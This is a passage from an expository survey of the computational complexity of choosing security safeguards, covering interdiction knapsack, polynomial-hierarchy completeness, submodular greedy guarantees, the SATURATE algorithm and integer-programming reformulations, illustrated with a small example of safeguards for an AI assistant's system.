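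- If there are only d different costs, the work is at most about n^(2d+1) operations. Agnarsson and colleagues consider this case realistic because there are only so many encryption methods and security designs, each with its own cost to break. But with five different costs, the work can already grow with the eleventh power of n.

For the general case, the approximation algorithm rounds the costs down and finds an attack worth at least as much as the best one within budget A. The true cost of this attack is at most (1 + ε)A.

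### A defence that works against every attack

Agnarsson and colleagues take the system as given. If a defender can change it by buying safeguards, the problem is to decide whether the defender can afford a set of safeguards under which every attack within budget A collects less than G.

A single successful attack proves that a portfolio fails. Proving that a portfolio works means ruling out every attack, and nobody knows a way to do this that is always short and easy to check. The question has the form

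$$\exists S\ \ \forall T:\ \text{attack } T \text{ fails against portfolio } S$$

where a program can quickly check any one pair of S and T. Questions of this form make up the class Σ₂ᵖ, the second level of the *polynomial hierarchy*. NP is the first level, where the question is only whether something exists. The third level adds another "there exists" at the end, and so on. A problem is complete for a level if it belongs to that level and is at least as hard as everything else in it. If P equals NP, the whole hierarchy collapses into P, but most researchers expect each level to be strictly harder than the one below.

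*On the Computational Complexity of Bilevel Integer Linear Programming* (2026) explains that a two-player problem stays in NP if a structural condition guarantees that the second player's problem can be solved in polynomial time. Having two players is therefore not enough to put a problem on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Shortest-path interdiction, for example, is in NP because it meets this condition.

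Now suppose that the containers are separate and each safeguard makes one of them impenetrable. The defender removes some prizes, and the attacker then solves a knapsack problem with the rest. This is the *interdiction knapsack* problem. *A Complexity and Approximability Study of the Bilevel Knapsack Problem* proves that it is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, even if each prize is worth exactly what it costs the attacker. The paper proves that two other two-player knapsack problems are also complete for this level. In one, the first player sets the size of the second player's knapsack. In the other, the first player packs items into a knapsack that both players share.

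Ordinary knapsack and those other two problems become easy when the numbers are small, but interdiction knapsack remains NP-complete. It is in NP in this case because dynamic programming can test a portfolio quickly, but Caprara and colleagues show by a reduction from vertex cover that choosing the portfolio is still hard.

For example, a small instance built in the same way has three small prizes worth 8, 9 and 11, and three large ones worth 32, 30 and 29. Each prize costs the attacker as much as it is worth, and the attacker has a budget of 49. The defender has a budget of 2, and removing a prize costs 1 if it is small and 3 if it is large.

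The attacker can spend the whole budget in three ways: 32 + 8 + 9, 30 + 8 + 11 or 29 + 9 + 11. Each large prize goes with one pair of small prizes, as an edge in a graph joins two vertices. To stop the attacker from reaching 49, the defender has to remove at least one small prize from every pair. Removing only one small prize leaves one pair intact, so the defender needs to remove two. Removing 9 and 11 is best, because it limits the attacker to 40.

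Problems on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy can still have good approximations. For interdiction knapsack, Caprara and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that keeps the attacker's gain within any chosen percentage of the lowest achievable, the first such result for a problem this hard. For the other two problems, they show that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any finite approximation ratio unless P equals NP.

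Equal costs make the problem easier only if they apply to the attacker. *Complexity Results on the Bi-Level Interdiction Knapsack Problem with Unit Interdiction Costs* (Hosteins, 2026) proves that the problem remains complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy when every removal costs the defender the same. If every prize costs the attacker the same instead, the problem is only NP-complete, because the attacker takes the most valuable prizes left and a portfolio is therefore easy to test.

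### When the defender can react

Defenders can often respond after an attack begins, for example by disconnecting machines. *Complexity of the Multilevel Critical Node Problem* (Nabli, Carvalho and Hosteins, 2020) studies a game with three moves on a network. The defender first vaccinates some nodes, the attacker infects some of the others, and the defender then protects some of those not directly infected. Each move has its own budget. The infection spreads along connections but cannot enter vaccinated or protected nodes. The problem is to decide whether the defender can choose a vaccination that, whatever the attack, leaves some way to protect nodes so that at least K are saved, or nodes worth at least K in total if their values differ.

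Nabli and colleagues classify the full game and its parts. In a directed network, infection can cross a connection in only one direction.

| Moves left to decide | Undirected, all costs and values 1 | Directed, all costs and values 1 | Costs and values vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Attack, with no protection afterwards | Polynomial time | NP-complete | NP-complete |
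| Attack, then protection | NP-hard | NP-hard | Complete for level 2 |
| Vaccination, then attack | NP-complete | Complete for level 2 | Complete for level 2 |
| All three | NP-hard | Level-2-hard | Complete for level 3 |

The attack is easy in the first column because one infection takes over a whole connected group of nodes, so the attacker infects the largest groups. In a directed network, the areas that two infections reach can overlap, so choosing the best combination is hard. The "hard" entries in the last row are lower bounds. Boggio Tomasaz, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the completeness of several fortification-interdiction games in the Polynomial Hierarchy*, later proved that the full game is complete for the third level even when every cost and value is 1.

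A third move does not always add a level. Boggio Tomasaz and colleagues also consider an operator who makes some connections in a network immune, waits for an attacker to disrupt others, and then takes the shortest remaining route. This problem is complete for the second level, not the third, because the final move is easy to compute.

Nabli and colleagues also caution that a game can be easy to solve even when part of it is hard. If the defender has enough budget to vaccinate every node, the best first move is obviously to do so, even if planning an attack on a partly vaccinated network would be hard.

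### An attacker who adapts to failed steps

*Enhancing Network Resilience through Machine Learning-powered Graph Combinatorial Optimization* (Goel, 2023) studies attacks on Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions on Windows networks. The attacker tries to reach Domain Admin, the most privileged account, and the defender can block a fixed number of steps. Each step can succeed, fail or lead to detection. Detection ends the attack, but after a failure, such as a password that is too strong, the attacker can try another step from any position already gained.

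In an earlier model that Goel cites, the attacker follows a single path to the end, and Dijkstra's algorithm finds the best path. An adaptive attacker needs a plan for every combination of untried, successful and failed steps. With 120 steps, there are 3^120 combinations, a 58-digit number.

Even calculating the attacker's chance of success is hard. Suppose the attacker is never detected and each step fails with probability one half. The attacker then loses nothing by trying every step, and succeeds if the steps that work connect the start to the target. All patterns of success and failure are equally likely, so the chance of success is the fraction of patterns that contain a connection. With one direct step and one two-step detour, this is 5/8. No known method can count the connecting patterns quickly in every large network.

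Counting problems like this make up the class *#P*. They are at least as hard as the corresponding yes-or-no problems, since counting the solutions shows whether any exist. Toda proved that a fast method for #P-hard problems would also give fast methods for every problem in the polynomial hierarchy.

Goel proves that the defender's problem is #P-hard even if the defender can block only one step. In the proof, one branch to the target runs through a random network like the one above, and the other depends on a single step with a known chance of success. The defender should block whichever branch is more likely to succeed. Anyone who could always make this choice could vary the known chance to work out the network branch's exact chance of success, which is a #P-hard problem.

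The proof relies on exact probabilities. For a fixed attack plan, 10,000 simulated attempts will usually estimate the chance of success to within one percentage point, which is enough unless the two branches are nearly tied. But simulating one plan does not identify the attacker's best plan.

### When the defender cannot see the attacker

During an intrusion, defenders often have only alerts and log files to go on. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (Hammar, 2024) models the choice of responses under this uncertainty. Against an attacker whose behavior is fixed, the general problem is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and it contains the whole polynomial hierarchy.

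For an attacker who adapts to the defence, Hammar cites a still higher class, from *Competition Adds Complexity* (Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2007). The paper studies competing teams whose members see only part of the situation. Deciding whether one team has a strategy with a positive expected reward is complete for NEXP with an oracle for NP. NEXP is like NP, except that solutions can be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. The oracle answers any NP question in one step. NEXP is known to differ from P, so the team problem has no polynomial-time algorithm even if P equals NP.

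Hammar's game has one defender and one attacker who sees everything, so the hardness result for teams does not automatically apply to it. *Partially Observable Games for Secure Autonomy* (2020) notes that finding optimal strategies for the general form of these games is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can do it in every case. It suggests looking for good strategies that use limited memory.

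### One call to a solver is no longer enough

Organisations often tackle NP-hard problems by writing them as integer programs, with linear constraints and whole-number variables, and giving them to a commercial solver. Caprara and colleagues point out that a problem complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy can't be written as an integer program of polynomial size unless the hierarchy collapses. According to *Proximity-based approximation algorithms for integer bilevel programs* (2024), solving such a problem may require solving either exponentially many NP-complete problems or a single exponentially large one.

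In practice, programs solve the defender's and attacker's problems in turn. *Bilevel Knapsack with interdiction constraints* (Caprara, Carvalho and colleagues, 2016) describes a loop that keeps a list of known attacks. One call to a solver finds the best defence against the list, and a second finds the attacker's best response to that defence. If the response is worth more than the first call predicted, the program adds it to the list and repeats.

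For the six prizes above, the list might start with the attack 32 + 8 + 9. The best defence removes 8 and 9, with a predicted loss of 32, but the attacker can respond with 32 + 11 = 43. With both attacks on the list, the best defence removes 9 and 11, with a predicted loss of 40. The attacker's best response is also worth 40, so the loop stops.

Two rounds were enough here, but the number of possible attacks doubles with each additional prize, and in the worst case the list can grow exponentially. If the defender has a hard third move, each search for the attacker's best response needs its own loop.

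Many instances can still be solved quickly. Weninger and Fukasawa (2023), in *A fast combinatorial algorithm for the bilevel knapsack problem with interdiction constraints*, tested nine kinds of interdiction knapsack instance with up to 500 items. On seven of them, their method solved all 50 instances in an average of less than 1.2 seconds. The other two were subset-sum problems, where each item's value equals its weight, as in the six-prize example. On those, it solved only 42 of 50 within an hour.

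A defender who can randomise and accept a small error may also need less computation. *On the complexity of succinct zero-sum games*, by Fortnow, Impagliazzo and colleagues, studies games in which a short program computes the payoff for any pair of choices, though the full payoff table would be exponentially large. Finding the exact value of such a game can take exponential time, but a randomised algorithm can find nearly optimal mixed strategies with a polynomial number of calls to an NP solver.

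### Do defenders need to assume an optimal attacker?

Real attackers cannot solve every NP-hard problem either, so planning for one who always finds the best attack may seem excessive. Agnarsson and colleagues point out that the hardness of their model hinders an attacker planning a campaign as well as a defender assessing the system. They also conclude that the costs of breaking into different layers should vary, because equal costs make the attacker's problem easy.

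But worst-case hardness gives little protection to a particular system. If the costs are modest whole numbers, the attacker can use the same dynamic programming as the defender. Otherwise, the attacker can use the approximation algorithm and overspend by a few per cent. Varying the costs may be sensible for other reasons, but it does not stop an attacker who can use these methods.

The defender needs to know that no attack reaches the threshold, whereas an attacker needs only one that does, and may find it by luck or with a rough heuristic. A defender who simulates the attacker with a heuristic that misses good attacks will overestimate the system's safety.

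Attackers also differ in what they know. Hammar assumes that the attacker sees everything, partly because defenders rarely know what information an attacker has and partly because insiders may have full knowledge. Agnarsson and colleagues make a similar assumption and note that an attacker who knows less can do no better. This assumption gives a safe upper limit on the damage, but it can lead the defender to spend money on stopping attacks that nobody would find, when that money might do more good against ordinary ones.

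A defender can often avoid the hard calculation by assuming an attacker slightly stronger than the real one. For interdiction knapsack, Caprara and colleagues let the attacker take fractions of prizes, which turns the defender's problem into a single integer program. This quickly led to an optimal defence in almost all their experiments. The method fails on the six prizes because an attacker who can take fractions gets 49 whichever two small prizes the defender removes.

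For the game-over model, the approximation algorithm provides a similar test. If the attack it finds is worth less than G, no attacker with budget A can win. If the attack is worth G or more, an attacker with a budget of at most (1 + ε)A can win. A defender who accepts that margin can again test a portfolio quickly, although choosing one remains hard. In the office example, an attacker can't reach the threshold of 10 with a budget of 8 but can with 9, and a defender worried about the first budget should probably worry about the second too.

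## Diminishing returns and the guarantees of approximation

Finding the best portfolio is NP-hard in most of the versions above, so a defender may settle for one that is provably close to the best. How close a fast algorithm can get depends largely on whether the attacker reacts to the defences.

### Attackers who do not react

Suppose the attacker takes each route with a fixed probability, whatever the defender buys. This is a better description of automated scans and mass phishing than of a targeted intrusion. Let w_π be the probability of route π, and let r_iπ be the fraction of the attacker's chance that safeguard i leaves on that route, which is 1 if the safeguard does not affect it. If every unguarded step succeeds and the steps fail independently, the *average risk* is

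$$A(S)=\sum_{\pi}w_\pi\prod_{i\in S}r_{i\pi}$$

and the portfolio S reduces risk by f(S) = 1 − A(S). A program does not always have to list the routes to calculate this. If the graph has no cycles and the attacker chooses each next step with fixed probabilities, one pass through the nodes is enough, even with a billion routes.

A function f is *submodular* if adding something to a larger set never gains more than adding it to a smaller set contained in it. For portfolios S ⊆ T and a safeguard j outside T, this means

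$$f(S\cup\{j\})-f(S)\ \ge\ f(T\cup\{j\})-f(T)$$

The reduction in average risk has this property. Adding safeguard j to S gains

$$f(S\cup\{j\})-f(S)=\sum_{\pi}w_\pi\,(1-r_{j\pi})\prod_{i\in S}r_{i\pi}$$

Replacing S with the larger portfolio T only multiplies each product by more factors between 0 and 1, so neither the terms nor the gain can grow.

Dutta, Gharesifard and Smith (2026), in *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control*, give general rules that lead to the same conclusion. On a single route, safeguards add up on the logarithmic scale, and the reduction in risk is 1 − e^(−L), where L is the total length. This curve rises and flattens, and applying a curve of that shape to a sum always gives a submodular function. A weighted sum of submodular functions is also submodular, so the average reduction over routes is too.

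In the AI assistant's system, suppose the three routes are equally likely. Without any safeguards the average risk is 1.

| Safeguard | Reduction if bought first | Reduction if bought after G |
|---|---|---|
| G, gateway approval | 0.400 | – |
| K, hardware key | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| F, document filter | 0.167 | 0.067 |
| P, prompt classifier | 0.167 | 0.067 |

The document filter halves the risk on one of the three routes. Once gateway approval has cut that route's risk to 0.4, the filter removes 0.2 instead of 0.5. The hardware key keeps its full value because no other control covers its route.

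### Buying the most useful safeguard first

Suppose for now that all safeguards cost the same and the budget covers k of them. The *greedy algorithm* buys whichever safeguard reduces the risk most, recalculates the gains, and repeats until it has bought k.

With k = 2, the greedy algorithm buys G and then K, the best pair in the example, but it does not always find the best pair. For example, there might be six equally likely routes and three safeguards, where the first completely blocks routes 1 to 3, the second routes 4 to 6, and the third routes 2 to 5. The greedy algorithm buys the third safeguard first because it blocks four routes, and either of the others then blocks only one more. The first two together would have blocked all six.

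Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that the loss is never very large, as long as f is submodular and an extra safeguard never does harm. Faenza (2021), in *Submodular functions*, gives the short proof. Let S* be the best portfolio of k safeguards and S_ℓ the greedy portfolio after ℓ purchases. Adding all of S* to S_ℓ would bring the reduction to at least f(S*). Because returns diminish, those k additions together gain no more than the sum of what each would gain on its own at this point. The greedy algorithm's next purchase gains at least as much as any one of them, so

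$$f(S^*)-f(S_\ell)\ \le\ k\,\bigl[f(S_{\ell+1})-f(S_\ell)\bigr]$$

Each purchase therefore closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best portfolio. After k purchases, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of its original size, which is always less than 1/e, or about 0.37. It follows that

$$f(S_k)\ \ge\ \Bigl(1-\frac1e\Bigr)f(S^*)\ \approx\ 0.63\,f(S^*)$$

The guarantee is slightly better for small k: 75% for two safeguards and 67% for five.

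A defender can use the same inequality to show that a particular portfolio does better than the general guarantee, without knowing the best portfolio. G and K together reduce the average risk by 0.7, and adding either F or P would reduce it by another 0.067. No pair of safeguards can therefore reduce the risk by more than 0.7 + 0.133 = 0.833, so G and K achieve at least 84% of the best possible reduction.

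Measuring how quickly returns diminish can also sharpen the guarantee. Dutta and colleagues define the *curvature* c as the largest share of its value that any safeguard loses when all the others are already in place. In the example, the filters lose the most. Each is worth 0.167 alone and 0.067 when added last, a loss of 60%. The greedy guarantee becomes (1 − e^(−c))/c, which is 75% for c = 0.6. If safeguards do not overlap at all, c is zero and the greedy choice is optimal.

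Diminishing returns also save computing time. A safeguard's gain never rises as the portfolio grows, so a gain calculated earlier is an upper limit on the gain now. Faenza's notes describe a "lazy" version of the algorithm that recalculates the most promising safeguard first. If its new gain exceeds the old gains of all the others, the algorithm can select it without recalculating the rest.

### Why 63% is the limit

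Krause, McMahan and colleagues use the greedy algorithm in *Sensor Placement for Outbreak Detection in Computer Security* to decide where to put sensors that detect a virus spreading through a network. They note that 63% is the best guarantee any polynomial-time algorithm can give unless P equals NP, which follows from Uriel Feige's 1998 work on covering problems. Feige showed that it is NP-hard to distinguish collections in which some k sets cover everything from collections in which no k sets cover more than about 63%. An algorithm with a better guarantee could distinguish them.

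The limit also applies to average risk. If each item to be covered has its own equally likely route, and each set has its own safeguard that blocks its members' routes, the reduction in average risk equals the fraction of items covered.

Real security work often violates the conditions for this guarantee. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) warns that the guarantee does not automatically hold when the gains are noisy estimates, when costs differ, or when earlier choices change what later ones can achieve. In its example, exactly one of two conclusions about a system is valid, each with probability one half. A preliminary check reveals which one it is but resolves nothing by itself. If the check points to the first conclusion, the chance that a test designed for that conclusion will succeed rises from one half to one. The check therefore makes the test more valuable, which is the opposite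 of diminishing returns. Similarly, logging software becomes more valuable when the defender also pays someone to read the logs.

### Safeguards with different costs

When costs differ, the natural change is to buy the safeguard with the largest gain per unit of money among those that still fit the budget. As in the knapsack example, this can leave money unused, and the result can be arbitrarily worse than the best choice. With a budget of 100, the defender would buy a safeguard that costs 1 and reduces the risk by 0.02, leaving too little for one that costs 100 and reduces it by 0.9.

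A common remedy is to take the better of the greedy portfolio and the best single safeguard. Researchers already knew that the fraction of the best reduction this guarantees lies between 42.7% and 42.945%. Baliga, Xie and Byju (2026) established the exact figure, about 42.944%, in *Greedy+Singleton for knapsack-constrained monotone submodular maximization has approximation ratio exactly β*.

In their worst case, the best portfolio consists of two large safeguards, each costing about 46% of the budget, and a small one. Many cheap measures are also available, each slightly better value for money than the safeguards and each removing a little of the risk that the safeguards would have removed. The greedy algorithm buys cheap measures and then the small safeguard, after which it can't afford either of the large ones, so the risk that only they could have removed remains.

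The guarantee also depends on details of the program. If it stops at the first safeguard that does not fit, instead of skipping it to look for others, the guarantee falls to about 36%. If it also considers adding the best single safeguard at every stage of the greedy run, the guarantee rises to 50%. The problem mostly goes away when every safeguard is cheap compared with the budget. Baliga and colleagues show that greedy selection alone achieves at least 59% if no safeguard costs more than a tenth of the budget.

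Maxim Sviridenko recovered the full 63% guarantee for unequal costs in *A note on maximizing a submodular set function* (2004). His method starts from every affordable set of three safeguards, completes each one greedily by gain per unit of cost, and keeps the best result. It checks sets of one or two safeguards separately.

Faenza's version of the proof shows why three is enough. One of the starting sets contains the three safeguards from the best portfolio that add the most value when chosen in turn. From this set, the greedy algorithm may reach a safeguard from the best portfolio that does not fit the budget. If the defender could buy the first such safeguard anyway, the portfolio would have all the value of the starting three and at least 63% of the best portfolio's remaining value. Leaving it out loses at most a third of the value of the starting three, because each of them added at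 least as much when it was chosen. That leaves at least two thirds of their value, which is more than 63%. With a starting set of two, the same argument would guarantee only half of their value, which is too little.

This method can take a lot of computing time because the number of risk calculations can grow with the fifth power of the number of safeguards. With 60 safeguards, there are 34,220 starting sets and up to about 57 million risk calculations, which is practical if each calculation is quick. With 1,000 safeguards, there are more than 166 million starting sets.

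### When the attacker responds

If the attacker chooses the best remaining route, the defender wants to reduce the worst-case risk R(S). In the AI assistant's system, each of the four safeguards has zero value when bought alone, because at least one route remains completely open. The greedy algorithm therefore scores every first purchase the same as buying nothing.

The same problem returns once the defender holds G and K, because the two filters then reduce the risk only if the defender buys both. Each filter therefore reduces the risk more when the other is already in place, so the reduction in worst-case risk is not submodular.

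Minimizing average risk can lead to a different purchase. With a budget of 7, greedy selection by gain per unit of cost buys K, G and F. The last purchase, F, lowers the average risk from 0.3 to 0.233 but does not reduce the risk from an attacker who responds to the defenses.

Guarantees for functions that are only roughly submodular use the *submodularity ratio*. This is the sum of the separate gains from a group of safeguards divided by the gain from buying the whole group, in the worst case over all groups and starting portfolios. It is 1 for a submodular function. For a ratio of γ, Faenza gives a greedy guarantee of 1 − e^(−γ), so a ratio of one half guarantees 39% of the optimal value. But the two filters have separate gains of zero and a joint gain of 0.2, so both the ratio and the guarantee are zero.

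Small positive gains can mislead a greedy algorithm even more than zero gains. Krause, McMahan and colleagues give an example in *Selecting Observations against Adversarial Objectives* that translates easily into security. An attacker can choose between two attacks, and the defender can afford two of four safeguards. Two safeguards are specialised, and each gives full protection, scored as 1, against a different attack and none against the other. The other two are general, and each adds 0.01 to the protection against either attack, unless the specialised safeguard against that attack is already in place. Buying one specialised safeguard does not improve the worst score, so the greedy algorithm buys both general ones and ends with 0.02, whereas the two specialised safeguards would have scored 1.

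This is a case of *robust submodular selection*. There are several submodular functions f₁, …, f_m, one for each thing the attacker might do, and the defender wants the portfolio with the best worst score:

$$\max_{|S|\le k}\ \min_{i}\ f_i(S)$$

Krause and colleagues prove that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any positive fraction of the best score within the given budget, even a fraction that shrinks exponentially as the problem grows.

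This follows from the hardness of the hitting set problem. Suppose one safeguard can act on many routes and every unguarded route succeeds with certainty. The worst-case risk then falls below 1 only if every route has at least one safeguard. If k safeguards can cover every route, an algorithm that guarantees even a millionth of the best possible risk reduction must find such a set, and so it would solve hitting set. This holds whether the safeguards block the routes or only slow the attacker down. Shortest-path interdiction, where each purchase affects a single step, has its own limits on approximation, described earlier.

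Better approximation guarantees are possible against less powerful adversaries. For example, the defender's score might be a single submodular function of the safeguards that remain after an attacker disables some of them. *Robust monotone submodular function maximization* (2018) gives algorithms that guarantee a constant fraction of the best score in this setting, provided the attacker can disable only a limited number of safeguards.

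### Matching the best risk by spending more

If no algorithm can guarantee a useful result within the budget, the defender can ask how much extra money would be enough. The SATURATE algorithm, by Krause and colleagues, finds a portfolio whose worst score is at least as good as the best achievable with budget B, but the portfolio may cost up to α times B, for a known factor α.

For attack routes, let L_π(S) be the length that portfolio S gives to route π, measured as minus the logarithm of the attacker's chance. The algorithm then works as follows:

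1. Choose a target length c that every route should reach.
2. Count each route's length only up to the target, and average the results over the m routes:

$$\bar F_c(S)=\frac1m\sum_{\pi}\min\{L_\pi(S),\,c\}$$

3. Buy safeguards greedily, by gain in this average per unit of cost, until the average equals c.
4. If the portfolio costs more than αB, lower the target. Otherwise save the portfolio and raise the target. Repeat until the range of possible targets is small enough.

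The average in step 2 equals c exactly when every route has reached the target. Cutting off lengths at c prevents a very long route from making up for a short one. The cut-off also preserves diminishing returns, so greedy selection works well again, even though the defender's real aim is to improve the worst route.

With a budget of 7 and α = 1, the search in the AI assistant's system starts with a range of lengths from 0 to 1.61, the length of the shortest route when the defender buys everything.

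| Target length | Equivalent risk | Greedy purchases | Cost | Within the budget? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.45 | G, K | 5 | Yes |
| 1.21 | 0.30 | G, K, F, P | 9 | No |
| 1.01 | 0.37 | G, K, F, P | 9 | No |
| 0.91 | 0.40 | G, K | 5 | Yes |

The search converges on a length of 0.92 and returns G and K, the best portfolio for this budget. With a budget of 9, it would also buy the filters. Once G and K are in place, F still does not change the worst-case risk, but it raises the average by bringing the document route closer to the target. The algorithm can therefore buy F first and then P.

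The factor α comes from the same argument as the 63% guarantee. Suppose all costs are equal, lengths are whole numbers, and the cheapest portfolio that reaches the target contains k safeguards. Each greedy purchase closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap, so every k purchases shrink it by at least a factor of e. If the gap, summed over all routes, starts at M, about k ln M purchases bring it below 1. Since lengths are whole numbers, it is then zero. Krause and colleagues use a sharper version of this argument to get

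$$\alpha=1+\ln\Bigl(\max_{j}\sum_{\pi}L_\pi(\{j\})\Bigr)$$

where the maximum is the most length that any single safeguard adds to all the routes combined. The result also holds for unequal costs.

Suppose each safeguard halves the attacker's chance of success on up to 20 routes, and count one halving as one unit of length. Then α is 1 + ln 20, or about 4. Krause and colleagues describe the extra cost as slight, but few security teams could quadruple their budget. Measuring length in finer units weakens the guarantee, and using tenths of a halving adds another 2.3 to α.

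A graph can also have too many routes to list. If it has no cycles and the lengths are small whole numbers, a program can count the routes of each length without listing them. The algorithm can therefore still handle the 30-layer graph with more than a billion routes, but the guarantee would allow the portfolio to cost about twenty times the budget.

A fast algorithm with a substantially better guarantee is unlikely to exist. Krause and colleagues prove that if a fast algorithm could reduce α by any fixed percentage in general, every problem in NP could be solved in time n^(log log n), which is only slightly more than polynomial. That would be far faster than the 3-SAT algorithms known as of October 2026.

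In practice the extra money may not be needed. Krause and colleagues ran their experiments with α = 1, which keeps the portfolio within the budget but gives up the guarantee. In one experiment, they chose among 167 locations in the Pacific Northwest for rainfall sensors, aiming to minimise the greatest uncertainty at any location. SATURATE did much better than greedy selection and about as well as a carefully tuned search method, which it outperformed with 30 or more sensors. On larger problems it was also five to ten times faster. Although its plan targeted the worst location, the average uncertainty was comparable to that of a plan designed to minimise the average. The optimisation problem is the same when an attacker chooses a location in response to the sensor placement.

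### What a ratio means for risk

If an algorithm guarantees only half the best achievable length, the risk of its portfolio can be as high as the square root of the lowest achievable risk. The guarantee therefore becomes weaker as the best portfolio gets better. For example, when the lowest achievable risk is 0.0001, the algorithm's portfolio could have a risk of 0.01, which is a hundred times higher.

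The table compares three kinds of guarantee, whether or not an algorithm can provide them. Each entry is the highest risk the guarantee would allow.

| Lowest achievable risk | At least half the best length | At least 63% of the best reduction | At most twice the lowest risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.0002 |

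For average risk, the greedy algorithm's guarantee applies to the reduction in risk. It therefore never ensures a remaining risk below 0.37, however good the best portfolio is. The guarantee is useful when the budget can remove only part of the risk, but uninformative when the budget can buy nearly perfect protection.

A larger budget also narrows the gap here. If all safeguards cost the same and the greedy algorithm can buy 4.6 times as many as the best portfolio contains, the gap shrinks to 1% of its original size. If the lowest achievable average risk is 0.01, the greedy portfolio then leaves an average risk of at most about 0.02.

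SATURATE's guarantee holds whether risk is measured by route length or by probability, because it approximates the cost. If a portfolio's shortest route is at least as long as the best achievable, its worst-case risk is no higher than the best achievable.

The difference between small risks matters most when an attacker can try repeatedly. Over 100 independent attempts, a risk of 0.0001 per attempt gives a 1% chance of a breach, while a risk of 0.01 gives a 63% chance.

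## Solving realistic instances exactly or by heuristics

The guarantees above hold on every input, including inputs designed to defeat the algorithm. But a defender has only one system to protect, and a program can often find the best portfolio for that system exactly, even though the general problem is NP-hard.

### Turning two nested problems into one

The allocation problem is not an integer program as it stands, because the attacker's search for the best route sits inside the defender's choice of portfolio. Khouzani and colleagues found a way to remove the inner search, which Zhang and Malacaria (2025), in *Dealing with uncertainty in cybersecurity decision support*, summarise. It has four steps:

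1. Take logarithms, so that the attacker's best route becomes a shortest path.
2. Describe a route as a flow. Each step e gets a variable y_e, which is 1 if the attacker takes the step and 0 otherwise. One unit of flow leaves the start, one unit reaches the target, and at every other position the flow out equals the flow in. The attacker minimises the sum of ℓ_e(S)·y_e over all steps.
3. Let each y_e take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the attacker's problem into a linear program.
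4. Replace this linear program with its dual.

Allowing fractions in step 3 does not change the answer, as it usually would in a whole-number problem. A fractional flow divides the attacker among several routes, and their average length is never below that of the shortest. Formally, the flow constraints form a *totally unimodular* matrix, which guarantees that the linear program has a whole-number optimum.

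The *dual* of a linear program is a second linear program with one variable for each constraint of the first. The dual of a minimisation is a maximisation, and both have the same optimal value. Here the dual assigns a number d(v) to each position v and makes d(t) − d(s) as large as possible, where s is the start and t is the target. For each step from u to v, d(v) may exceed d(u) by at most the length of the step. To see why the maximum is the length of the shortest path, imagine the positions as beads and the steps as strings joining them. The start and the target can be pulled apart only until the shortest chain of strings between them is tight.

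The defender wants to maximise the length of the shortest path, which the attacker minimises. With the dual in place of the attacker's problem, both parts are maximisations, and a single program can handle them together:

$$\max\ d(t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(s)=0,\quad d(v)\le d(u)+b_e+\sum_i a_{ei}x_i\ \text{ for every step } e=(u,v),\quad \sum_i c_i x_i\le B,\quad x_i\in\{0,1\}$$

The variable x_i is 1 if the defender buys safeguard i, which costs c_i. Step e has length b_e when unguarded, and safeguard i adds a_ei to that length. This is the linear program for divisible spending, except that the defender must buy each safeguard whole. A safeguard that acts on many steps appears in the constraint for each of them.

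The method is fast on large graphs because a larger graph adds distance constraints but no yes-or-no choices. Khouzani and colleagues report that it typically finds the optimum for graphs with 20,000 nodes in less than four minutes. According to Zhang and Malacaria, these graphs averaged about 50,000 steps, with only 37 safeguards to choose from.

But a graph with 20,000 nodes may not represent a large network. *FASHION* notes that the method needs a graph with a separate node for each distinct set of attacker capabilities, and that such graphs grow exponentially with the network. If an attacker could hold any combination of 14 capabilities, the graph would have 16,384 nodes.

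### How a solver avoids checking every portfolio

The remaining difficulty is that safeguards must be bought whole. Solvers usually handle this by *branch and bound*. They first allow fractional purchases, which gives a limit that no real portfolio can beat. They then pick a safeguard that the fractional plan buys only in part and split the problem into two cases, one where it is bought and one where it is not. If the limit for a case is no better than a portfolio already found, the solver drops that case.

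For the AI assistant's system with a budget of 7, the fractional plan has a risk of 0.25 and buys only part of the hardware key K. The search could continue as follows:

- Without K, the risk is 1.
- With K but without the document filter F, the lowest possible risk is 0.4, and buying G and K achieves it.
- With K and F, fractional purchases could still reduce the risk to 0.37, but they buy only part of G. Buying all of G uses up the budget and gives 0.4, while leaving G out gives at best 0.5.

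No case beats 0.4, so G and K are optimal. Dropping cases saves little work with four safeguards, but with 37, dropping one after four decisions rules out about 8.6 billion portfolios at once.

A solver that runs out of time can still report the best portfolio it has found and a bound on how much better any other portfolio could be. If this search stopped after finding G and K, the defender would know that no affordable portfolio has a risk below 0.37. Such a bound is often more useful than an approximation ratio because it applies to the defender's own system.

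Buczkowski and colleagues built the method into a tool called CySecTool and tested it on the industrial control system of a medium-sized utility provider. The tool computed the best portfolios for all budgets in about 10 seconds on one computer and 18 on another. A defender can then see where extra money would make a difference. For the AI assistant, this happens only at budgets of 5 and 9.

Integer programming works less well when the attacker's problem is not a shortest path. *Strategic Attack & Defense in Security Diffusion Games* (2018) studies attacks that spread through a network and lets the attacker choose any strategy. Its integer program was efficient only on very small networks, so the experiments used networks of six nodes. The resulting defences beat most alternatives, but simple rules based on node centrality did nearly as well.

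### Small parameters in Active Directory graphs

Defenders of Active Directory networks often revoke individual permissions. Each step an attacker could take is then a separate candidate for blocking, so the defender may face thousands of yes-or-no choices. But the attack graphs of these networks have a special structure that algorithms can use.

A *fixed-parameter algorithm* runs in time at most f(k) times a fixed power of the input size n, where k is some feature of the input that stays small and f can grow exponentially or faster. *Practical Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of vertex cover, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether k nodes can touch every edge of a graph. An algorithm can solve it in time proportional to 1.2738^k + kn, which is about 50 million operations for k = 50 and a million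 nodes.

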